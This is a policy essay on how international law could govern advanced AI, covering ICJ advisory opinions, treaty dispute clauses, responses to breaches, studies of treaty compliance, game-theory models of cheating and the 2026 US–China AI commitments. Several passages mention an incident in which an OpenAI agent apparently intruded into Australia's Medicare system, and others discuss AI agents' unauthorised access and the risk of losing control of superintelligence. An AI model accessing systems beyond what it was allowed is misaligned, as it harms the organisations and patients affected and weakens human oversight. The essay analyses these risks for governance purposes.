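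For AI, the General Assembly is the best body to request an opinion, because it can ask any legal question and no state has a veto there. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, can also request opinions, but the Court might decide that military AI or loss of control over a model lies outside the agency's field. In 1996, the Court rejected a World Health Organization request about the legality of nuclear weapons for a similar reason.

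An AI treaty could also let its governing body ask an international court for a legal opinion. Under a new treaty on marine life in the high seas, the parties' conference, which first meets on 11 January 2027, may ask the law-of-the-sea tribunal whether a proposal the conference is considering conforms with the treaty. EJIL: Talk!'s *On a Matter or Involving It?* (2026) examines how far such questions may concern the work of other international bodies. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its governing bodies ask the ICJ for opinions if the UN General Assembly authorises the request. Governments could copy either arrangement to settle, for example, whether distillation counts towards a limit on training compute.

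An advisory opinion is not binding, but it can influence later decisions by courts and governments. Mauritius could not sue the United Kingdom at the ICJ over the Chagos Islands, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before its independence. In 2017 the General Assembly instead asked the Court for an opinion on the separation, and in 2019 the Court said that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. Britain at first dismissed the opinion as non-binding. In 2021 a chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal relied on the opinion in treating the islands as Mauritian, and in May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to give up sovereignty over them. E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ* (2025) predicts that the climate opinion will similarly help claimants in later lawsuits, including suits against companies.

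The procedure has risks. It is poorly suited to establishing contested technical facts, and it can be slow (the climate opinion took 28 months). The judges may also give an answer that helps the other side. When the General Assembly asked about nuclear weapons, the Court said in 1996 that their use would generally be unlawful but that it could not decide about a state whose survival was at stake, which was an answer the nuclear powers could accept. A question about AI should therefore be general and build on rules the Court has already accepted, such as what due diligence requires of a state whose companies develop AI agents that can act across borders. Asking whether the United States broke the law in June 2026 would invite the objection that the General Assembly was using the procedure to sue a state indirectly.

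### Could Australia sue over the Medicare intrusion?

Australia's standing declaration covers only disputes with "any other State accepting the same obligation", according to the text in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. The United States no longer accepts that obligation, so the declaration does not cover disputes with it.

No treaty clause seems to fit either. Both countries belong to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which allows a dispute to go to the ICJ only if the states concerned agree. A newer UN cybercrime convention lets one party go to the Court if arbitration cannot be arranged, but the United States did not sign it when it opened for signature in October 2025. Both conventions mainly require states to punish intentional crimes, which OpenAI denies committing. The panels under the two countries' free trade agreement hear only trade complaints.

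That leaves a special agreement, like the one the United States and Canada made to arbitrate pollution from the privately owned Trail smelter. The United States was the injured side in that dispute, but here it would be agreeing to defend itself over a minor incident, which it has no obvious reason to do. Australia could also file a case and publicly invite the United States to consent, as the Marshall Islands did with six of the states it sued, but that would probably achieve little beyond publicity.

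Even with jurisdiction, Australia would need a dispute with the United States itself. Albanese voiced "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Under the test in the Marshall Islands cases, a complaint to a company does not create a dispute with its government. Australia should send the US government a letter saying which duty it believes the United States has broken and how. The letter would take little effort and would preserve the claim in case a worse incident follows.

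For now, Australia can do more through its own law. TimesLIVE reports that new rules may oblige AI companies to report breaches they cause, modelled on an existing Australian rule that gives firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times. Internationally, Australia would do best to gather support for a General Assembly request.

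### A dispute clause for an AI treaty

An AI treaty could avoid most of these obstacles if it settled jurisdiction before any dispute arose. Its jurisdiction clause would need to work quickly and without the accused state's cooperation. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Stage | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Written claim | Day 0 | A party names the duty, the conduct and the remedy it wants |
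| Reply | Day 14 | The accused state answers, and the two sides consult |
| Technical report | Day 45 | The treaty's inspectors report the facts they can establish |
| Arbitration | From day 45 | Either side can start it, and an outside official fills any empty seat |
| Award | Day 225 | The arbitrators give a binding decision |
| Emergency order | Three days after a request, at any stage | A standing panel can order a pause or the preservation of logs |

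The clause should let any party sue, even one that was not harmed. It should forbid reservations and keep covering breaches from before a state withdrew, so that a government could not escape a claim as the United States tried to do in 1984. The written claim would remove any doubt about whether a dispute existed.

Governments will insist on a national security exception in any AI treaty, and its wording could make the rest of the treaty unenforceable. The WTO's main trade agreement lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States argues that only the member can judge this, but a panel in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether a genuine emergency existed and whether the state was acting in good faith. An AI treaty should expressly adopt the panel's reading, because otherwise a government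 could end a case by calling any frontier model a security matter.

The United States and China would probably still refuse to let arbitrators decide whether they may train a particular model. New START offers a more comfortable precedent, since it left disputes between the United States and Russia to a commission of diplomats from both countries. A realistic bargain would make arbitration compulsory for reporting deadlines, access for inspectors and the preservation of records, where a loss would be embarrassing but bearable. Disputes about whether a training run was lawful could go to a political council, with an advisory opinion available on what the treaty means. Judges would then be unable to decide the most dangerous disputes, but this arrangement would still be worth more than a broad clause that both countries opted out of when they joined.

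### Handling classified evidence

The evidence in such a case may be secret, such as an intercepted message, a satellite image that reveals the satellite's capabilities, or the code of a model worth billions of dollars. Courts have handled secret evidence cautiously. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce naval orders, citing secrecy, and the ICJ drew no conclusion against it. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court declined to order Serbia to hand over unredacted minutes of its defence council, which Bosnia believed would prove Serbia's role.

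Commercial disputes offer a better model. When the United States and the European Union fought at the WTO over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus, special rules let only approved people read the most sensitive company data, and only under secure conditions. An AI tribunal could let cleared experts examine logs or code at the developer's site and report only their answers to agreed questions. The treaty could also allow arbitrators to draw conclusions against a state that refuses even this. They should be more reluctant to do so when disclosure would expose a weapon than when it would only embarrass a company.

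Intelligence reports are harder to use as evidence, because the accused state cannot answer evidence it has not seen, and the accuser may have made a mistake. One solution is to let secret evidence justify an inspection but not a finding of breach. A government would show its intelligence in confidence to a small panel, which could order a visit to a suspected data centre. The arbitrators would then base their award only on what the inspectors found there. If the accused state refused the visit, the arbitrators could hold it responsible for the refusal without deciding what was in the building.

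## Responding to a breach, and what the evidence says about compliance

Arbitrators can hold a state responsible for refusing an inspection, but they can't force it to admit inspectors. The other parties then have to choose a response, which can range from an offer of help to, in a few cases, military force. The law limits the stronger responses more tightly, and they also put a heavier burden on the parties that use them.

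| Response | Who can take it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification and help | The treaty's secretariat or any party | Works only if the state wants to comply |
| Loss of treaty rights | The parties together, if the treaty allows it | The state must value the rights |
| Suspension for material breach | All the other parties, or sometimes one | Releases others from limits they wanted to keep |
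| Countermeasures | An injured state | Must be proportionate and peaceful |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Any state, within its trade commitments | Other suppliers may step in |
| Security Council measures | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Permanent members protect themselves and their friends |
| Force | A state under armed attack, or states the Council authorises | Danger of a wider war |

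### Help, and the loss of rights

In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties supported aid for closing the factories, but also demanded regular data and restricted Russia's CFC exports. Donor governments paid, and the factories stopped production at the end of 2000, almost five years late. Aid was the right response because Russia had reported its own breach and was short of money.

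Taking away a state's rights under a treaty puts more pressure on it. Under the treaty on trade in endangered species, a committee can recommend that all parties stop such trade with a country whose controls are poor. It did this to Italy in 1992, and Italy tightened its controls. Syria, by contrast, lost its vote in the chemical weapons organisation in 2021 and conceded nothing, since its government cared more about its secrets than about its vote. An AI treaty would need to offer something its members would miss, such as imported chips.

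### Suspending the treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a stronger response when a breach is material, meaning that a party has repudiated the treaty or violated a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one can suspend or end it. If it has more, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind, because one state's secret weapons endanger every state that has disarmed. Suspension normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

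The United States used this right against Russia. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a missile that a 1987 treaty banned. In February 2019 it suspended the treaty, citing material breach, and gave notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended that August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile of a kind the treaty had banned.

Suspending an AI treaty's limits on training in response to a breach could be worse than the breach. If China trained a forbidden model and the United States resumed its own training in response, every other country would face two dangerous projects. *Response to Professors Meyer, Ohlin and Lorite Escorihuela*, part of a debate about customary law, explains that reciprocity can enforce a rule only if states can aim their retaliation at the violator. An AI treaty should therefore let parties suspend benefits to the offender, such as chip sales, while the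 limits on training continue to bind everyone else.

### Countermeasures

A state needs no special justification for retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as ending aid or expelling diplomats. Countermeasures, which are lawful only as a reply to another state's breach, have stricter limits. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, the injured state must first call on the other state to comply, and normally offer to negotiate. It must stop once the other state complies. The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

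The International Court of Justice applied the proportionality test in 1997. Hungary had agreed to build a dam project on the Danube with Czechoslovakia, then abandoned it. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the water from the stretch of river along their border into a canal on its own territory. The Court held that Hungary had broken the agreement, but that taking so much of a shared river was out of proportion to the injury.

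Suppose a party to an AI treaty discovers a forbidden training run and wants to interrupt it by hacking the data centre. If it has asked the other government to stop the run, a temporary interruption might be a lawful countermeasure. Destroying the chips would be much harder to justify, because the damage would be permanent and other states might regard it as a use of force. If a company was doing the run on machines rented in a third country, hacking them could also violate that country's rights, which a countermeasure does not excuse.

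States disagree about whether a government that has suffered no injury may help one that has. Estonia said in 2019 that it may, France said it may not, and the Articles leave the question open. The disagreement matters less for a treaty whose breach radically changes every party's position, because the Articles then treat all the other parties as injured.

In the Medicare case, countermeasures would add little to Australia's options. Under its own law, Australia can stop buying OpenAI's services or regulate the company more strictly. A countermeasure against the United States, such as withholding a tariff cut that Australia had promised, would require a breach by the US government itself. If Australia were wrong about that breach, it would itself be violating international law by withholding the cut.

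### Sanctions, the Security Council and force

Many trade and financial sanctions are lawful as retorsion, since a state has no general duty to trade with another. If sanctions break a trade agreement, the state must justify them under an exception in that agreement or as countermeasures. Researchers disagree about how often sanctions work. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied 204 uses of sanctions and counted 34% as at least partly successful, with better results for modest demands. Robert Pape reviewed 40 successes from an earlier edition of their study and accepted only five, because in most of the others the target had conceded nothing or had yielded to force. But such counts miss cases in which the threat of sanctions was enough.

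The Security Council can order all UN members to apply sanctions, and it can authorise force. Without that authorisation, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, though Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also claim a right to act against an imminent attack, but few accept a right to strike a state because it might later build a weapon. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the strike.

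The United States defended its June 2025 strikes on Iran as collective self-defence with Israel. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, says that armed attacks on nuclear facilities used for peaceful purposes violate the UN Charter, according to the IAEA report that Tabnak published. The American argument is weak under Article 51 because inspectors had not found that Iran was building a bomb, let alone about to use one.

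MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence has the same difficulty, because it would allow military strikes on dangerous AI projects. States that joined would have consented to such strikes in advance, though lawyers disagree about whether that consent is valid, especially once a state has withdrawn it. The treaty's members could not waive the Charter's protection for a state that never joined, so they could lawfully strike it only with a Security Council resolution or in genuine self-defence.

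### How snapback reversed the veto

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way to restore UN sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council, including Russia and China, could veto. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, so Article 60 did not apply to it, but Security Council resolution 2231 gave the response to a breach legal force. Any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief, and a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.

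The arrangement also depended on who counted as a participant. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the following year. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, 13 of the other 14 Council members rejected or declined to support the attempt, most of them because the United States was no longer a participant.

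France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the nuclear deal, triggered snapback in August 2025. The Security Council failed to adopt resolutions that would have preserved sanctions relief, and the UN sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. They freeze Iranian assets, ban arms sales to Iran and restrict trade in missile technology. The European Union restored its own sanctions two days later.

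Russia and China do not accept that any of this was lawful. According to the United Nations summary of a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia argued that the three European governments and the United States had lost the right to use snapback by breaking the deal themselves. Russia has since added that resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. The expiry argument is weak because the sanctions returned three weeks earlier. The argument about breaking the deal is stronger against the United States than against the Europeans, who never formally left the deal, although they did little to deliver the trade it had promised Iran.

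The dispute has disabled much of the UN's own enforcement. By March, Russia and China had kept the Security Council's sanctions committee from getting a chair, and the committee was still paralysed in September (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). On 17 September they vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The sanctions remain in effect for states that recognise them. France is considering a monitoring group outside the UN, like the one that 11 governments set up for North Korea in 2024 after a Russian veto, according to the Greek news site Enikos.

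Snapback has not brought Iran back into compliance either. Iran abandoned the inspection procedure agreed in Cairo when the sanctions returned, as it had warned it would. A year later, Russia and China joined Iran in telling the IAEA's board that full inspections must wait for credible guarantees against new attacks, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Israel and the United States bombed Iran both before and after the sanctions returned, so nobody can tell what snapback would have achieved alone.

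An AI treaty could copy the reversed vote, but it should assign the response to states that can carry it out without a UN committee. For example, each party's licence to buy advanced chips could lapse after an adverse inspection report unless two-thirds of the parties voted to renew it. Once a licence lapsed, the main supplier countries would stop shipping chips to that party. The treaty should also specify whether a party that has itself broken the treaty can still trigger the response.

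### Management or enforcement

Threats and penalties matter less if most breaches of treaties are unintentional. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally want to keep their treaties, because governments negotiate texts that suit them, find it burdensome to reconsider every obligation, and feel bound by law. In their view, breaches usually result from vague wording, a lack of money or skilled officials, and the time it takes to change an economy. They therefore favored reports, discussion, technical help and clearer rules over sanctions, which are expensive and mostly imposed by powerful states on weak ones.

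George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is high, but said this proves little if treaties require only what states would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's depth as how much it requires states to change their behavior. States can gain more by cheating on a deep treaty while others comply, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. On this view, shallow treaties will show excellent compliance with little enforcement, and officials who conclude from this that enforcement is unnecessary will be disappointed when they sign a deep one.

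A Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia shows why a single case seldom settles the argument. The 1972 missile-defence treaty allowed such radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The United States complained for years, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The managers can point out that the treaty survived and that talks resolved the breach. The other side can reply that the Soviet Union built the radar deliberately, and gave it up when the United States made that a condition of a new arms treaty.

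Patterns across many treaties would be better evidence. If Chayes and Chayes are right, poor states should commit most breaches, and breaches should decline after those states receive aid or the parties clarify a rule. If Downs and colleagues are right, breaches should cluster where states gain most from cheating, even among rich and capable states, and compliance with deep treaties should fall when penalties disappear.

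Ronald Mitchell's 1994 study of oil pollution from ships comes close to such a test. Tanker crews widely ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching. But almost all owners obeyed a later rule that required equipment to reduce the discharges. Inspectors could see whether a ship had it, insurers and certifying firms asked for it, and ports could detain ships without it. The equipment was expensive, so the rule's success is evidence that a deep obligation can work if violations are visible and somebody can act on them. This supports Downs and colleagues on penalties, and also their opponents on designing rules that are easier to follow than to break.

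Both accounts probably apply to AI, but to different duties. A country that fails to report an incident because it has no competent agency needs help, but technical advice will not sway a government that has decided to hide a large training run.

### A review of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for quantitative studies of treaties with more than two parties, and found 224. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically. The treaties covered six areas.

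Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, shipping and security, the combined results showed no significant effect in the intended direction. A few results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. Studies also associated the main postwar trade agreement with less child labour.

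The team also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. It defined enforcement mechanisms as specific penalties that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement as a comparison, so the researchers did not pick it out afterwards because it looked good.

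Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to do better. Steven Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies measuring change from the date of signature found larger effects than those measuring from ratification, while those measuring from entry into force found none. He and Poirier infer that negotiation and public attention may change behaviour more than legal obligation does.

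These findings favour Downs and colleagues, but less decisively than the title suggests. A combined result near zero can mean that treaties fail, or that the studies are too few or too crude to detect success. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties have either not worked or lacked rigorous study. The team converted each result into a statistic that compares the estimated effect with its margin of error. This makes results on child labour and trade flows comparable, but the statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. The review also left out two-party agreements such as New START, which are the nearest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

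### States choose which treaties to join

A more serious problem is that states choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members may already differ. If 20 countries with clean rivers sign a river treaty and 20 with dirty rivers do not, the members will have cleaner rivers even if the treaty does nothing. This bias can also make a treaty look harmful. *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (Hathaway, 2007) argues that a state's willingness to join depends largely on whether its own courts and politics would enforce the treaty. A dictator with no independent courts can therefore sign a ban on torture with little risk that it will be enforced, and a simple comparison might then make the ban appear to cause torture. This may explain some of the harmful effects in the 2022 review.

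The enforcement finding has the same weakness. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. If so, penalties would be correlated with compliance without causing it.

Researchers have tried to correct for this. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions mostly screened out states that would have broken it. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted that selection was a problem, but still found that the commitment changed behaviour when they compared members with similar non-members. Chilton and Posner (2018) warn that researchers may also credit human rights treaties with improvements that were already under way. This could explain the large effects that the review found at signature, if governments sign when they have already begun to change.

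In security, the area closest to frontier AI, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reported in 2016 that membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made states less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the kinds of state that joined. Their result depends on how well they measured governments' prior intentions, which governments hide. It is still a reason not to assume that the review's average applies to every arms treaty.

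More recent work has not replaced the review. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* proposes scoring environmental treaties on their membership, budget, enforcement and other features. The score estimates what a treaty could achieve if states fully complied, not whether they do. Earlier, Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) found that monitoring and enforcement provisions did not noticeably deter states from joining environmental treaties, while offers of assistance attracted them. Drafters may therefore be able to include penalties without discouraging states from joining, at least where the stakes are modest.

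### How long cheating can stay hidden

A simple game shows how detection and punishment can support restraint when no court can. Two states play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each period, a state gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both press on, and 5 if it cheats while the other holds back. Both start by holding back. If one discovers that the other has cheated, both press on from then on.

Let d be the weight a state gives to the next period. If d is 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90% of the same benefit now. A low d can mean an impatient government, or one that expects the treaty to collapse soon anyway. Permanent restraint is worth

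3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

If the other side takes k periods to detect cheating, the cheater gets 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every later one, which is worth

[5(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏ]/(1 − d)

Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, or dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Periods before detection (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

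Slow inspection therefore requires very patient governments. The same calculation supports Downs and colleagues. Suppose detection takes four periods. If a deeper treaty raises the reward for cheating from 5 to 9, the d that states need rises from 0.84 to 0.93. If the reward stays at 5 but sanctions cut the cheater's later payoff from 1 to −3, the d they need falls to 0.71.

Punishing forever is risky because inspectors raise false alarms, and a single mistake would end cooperation for good. A shorter punishment can also deter cheating. If cheating is detected after one period and both states then abandon restraint for two periods before returning to it, a d (the weight a state gives the next period relative to the current one) of about 0.62 is enough. One period of punishment would never deter a state that gave the next period even slightly less weight than the current one.

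### When one success ends the game

The whole calculation assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater. With advanced AI, a government might believe that one secret project could give it such a lead, in weapons or in further AI research, that no rival could ever make it pay. Suppose that cheating has a probability p of bringing lasting dominance, worth 10 per period, by the time the other side detects it. Otherwise the cheater gets 1 as before. Restraint now requires

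dᵏ(4 − 9p) ≥ 2

With d = 0.9 and k = 4, the agreement fails once p exceeds about 11%. If p is above 22%, it fails however large d is, because a more patient state also gives more weight to permanent dominance. The numbers are invented, but the problem does not depend on them, since repetition deters cheating only while the cheater fears punishment in later rounds.

One reply is to set the limit far below the dangerous level, so that a cheater needs a long time to get from the first violation to dominance. The Iran deal did this, aiming to keep Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. A low cap on training compute follows the same logic. In the model, a low limit reduces p, but only if inspectors can detect small violations of it.

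Another reply is that dominance might end in a loss of control, which would harm the winner too. If the chance of this were even and the outcome were worth −20 per period, dominance would have an average value of −5, and cheating would be less attractive than in the original game. This is a good argument to put to officials, but it restrains only those who believe it, and each state must also think that the other believes it. Governments could also narrow the gap in payoffs between restraint and victory by sharing the benefits of safe AI, although a promise to share is hard to enforce against a state that has already won.

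Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered a harsher answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres, and think this threat can deter states from trying. Punishment would become possible again because it would come before the cheater grew too strong. But the rival has to recognise the project in time, and a strike would usually violate the UN Charter. The threat also gives a state reason to hide and disperse its computers, and inspectors could lose track of them, as the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the bombing in 2025.

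## Whether states will agree on advanced AI

The United States and China would have less reason to threaten each other's data centres if they could agree on what neither will build. By the end of November 2026, that year's summits had produced only two specific written promises on AI, neither of them in a treaty. The two countries promised to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. The US Treasury secretary also reported an unwritten agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions.

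### What the United States and China have agreed

Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

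The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue is about AI in general, not just the systems beyond human ability that the MIRI draft would prevent. China's foreign ministry announced the same two measures but kept the term "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

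In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let either country alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

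Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the agreement is not in any written statement from the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

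The two halves of Bessent's sentence also differ. A drone may not choose its own target if humans must take part in any military decision, but it may if only major actions need a human. The word "involved" also doesn't indicate how much the human has to do, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved in each. American policy is moving towards more autonomy, with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

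Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what these would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November went beyond the leaders' own conversation. The Korea Times had expected the promise to refer to the Shenzhen summit, and press accounts of that summit mention no separate session for technical experts. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account pledged greater cooperation on AI. The next opportunity to put something in writing is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December.

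All of this is a political commitment. The two governments each published their own description of the September deal, and neither description suggests that they meant to create legal duties.

### What the incident channel still needs

Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that it could be a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and asked who would staff each end of the channel. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knows what kind of notice each side would give.

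Experts interviewed by VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected notices to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

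The lower threshold is better to start with, because staff would practise on minor cases before handling a serious one. It would also produce many notices, since OpenAI alone had contacted more than 100 organisations by October. The governments could let technical staff exchange routine reports within 72 hours and reserve urgent calls for attacks that are still under way or doing damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

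Bessent's description also does not make clear whether an attack using a Chinese company's open-weight model would count as an incident involving a Chinese model. Chinese companies have released many such models, and criminals in a third country could use one to attack an American hospital without the Chinese government knowing. A definition based on who operates the system, or where its computers are, would be easier to apply than one based on who trained it.

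A government also can't pass on a warning promptly if a company delays giving it, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. Triolo said both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff dedicated to the channel. China already has part of such a system. Since November 2025, it has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

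A clause on unauthorised access by AI agents could be short. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. That clause specifies the event, the danger and the deadline in one sentence.

Even a well-designed channel fails if one side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The AI channel should therefore be run by technical staff who talk every month, so that using it during a crisis is routine.

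### What governments and companies want

In his speech at the APEC summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and said the United States would not let it happen, the news agency Interfax-Ukraine reported. He also called the technology almost completely good but said its bad elements needed careful handling. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd.

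These statements are compatible if Trump's objection is to rules made by the UN or the G20. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the United States asked the G20 not to govern AI. This administration is therefore more likely to agree to a bargain with China than to a treaty open to all states.

China supports international coordination more readily. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. But the next month its government published a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030, and it has given no sign that it would slow development. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

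Chinese scholars also suspect that American proposals are meant to preserve an American lead. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. The same article calls three-way nuclear arms talks unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. If Beijing reasons the same way about AI, it will resist any limit that would keep it in its present position.

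The UN offers information and a place to talk. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warned in July 2026 that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It added that governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that month, and a second is due in New York in May 2027.

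Governments disagreed about how independent the UN's AI panel should be. Developing countries wanted some government guidance and a bigger role in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The resulting panel is faster than the UN's climate panel, which takes six or seven years per assessment and has governments approve the summary. But governments find it hard to dispute a summary they have approved line by line, and nobody can hold the United States or China to the AI panel's findings in that way. Four of the AI panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies, which may also weaken its standing in countries that distrust those firms.

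Middle powers have their own reasons to want rules. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued in January 2026 that such countries should cooperate on AI so that they don't have to choose between dominant states and giant technology firms. These countries control some of the suppliers and markets that AI companies need, but they cannot reassure the United States and China about each other.

Some of the people building frontier AI have asked for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. VOA reports that on 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr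 Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

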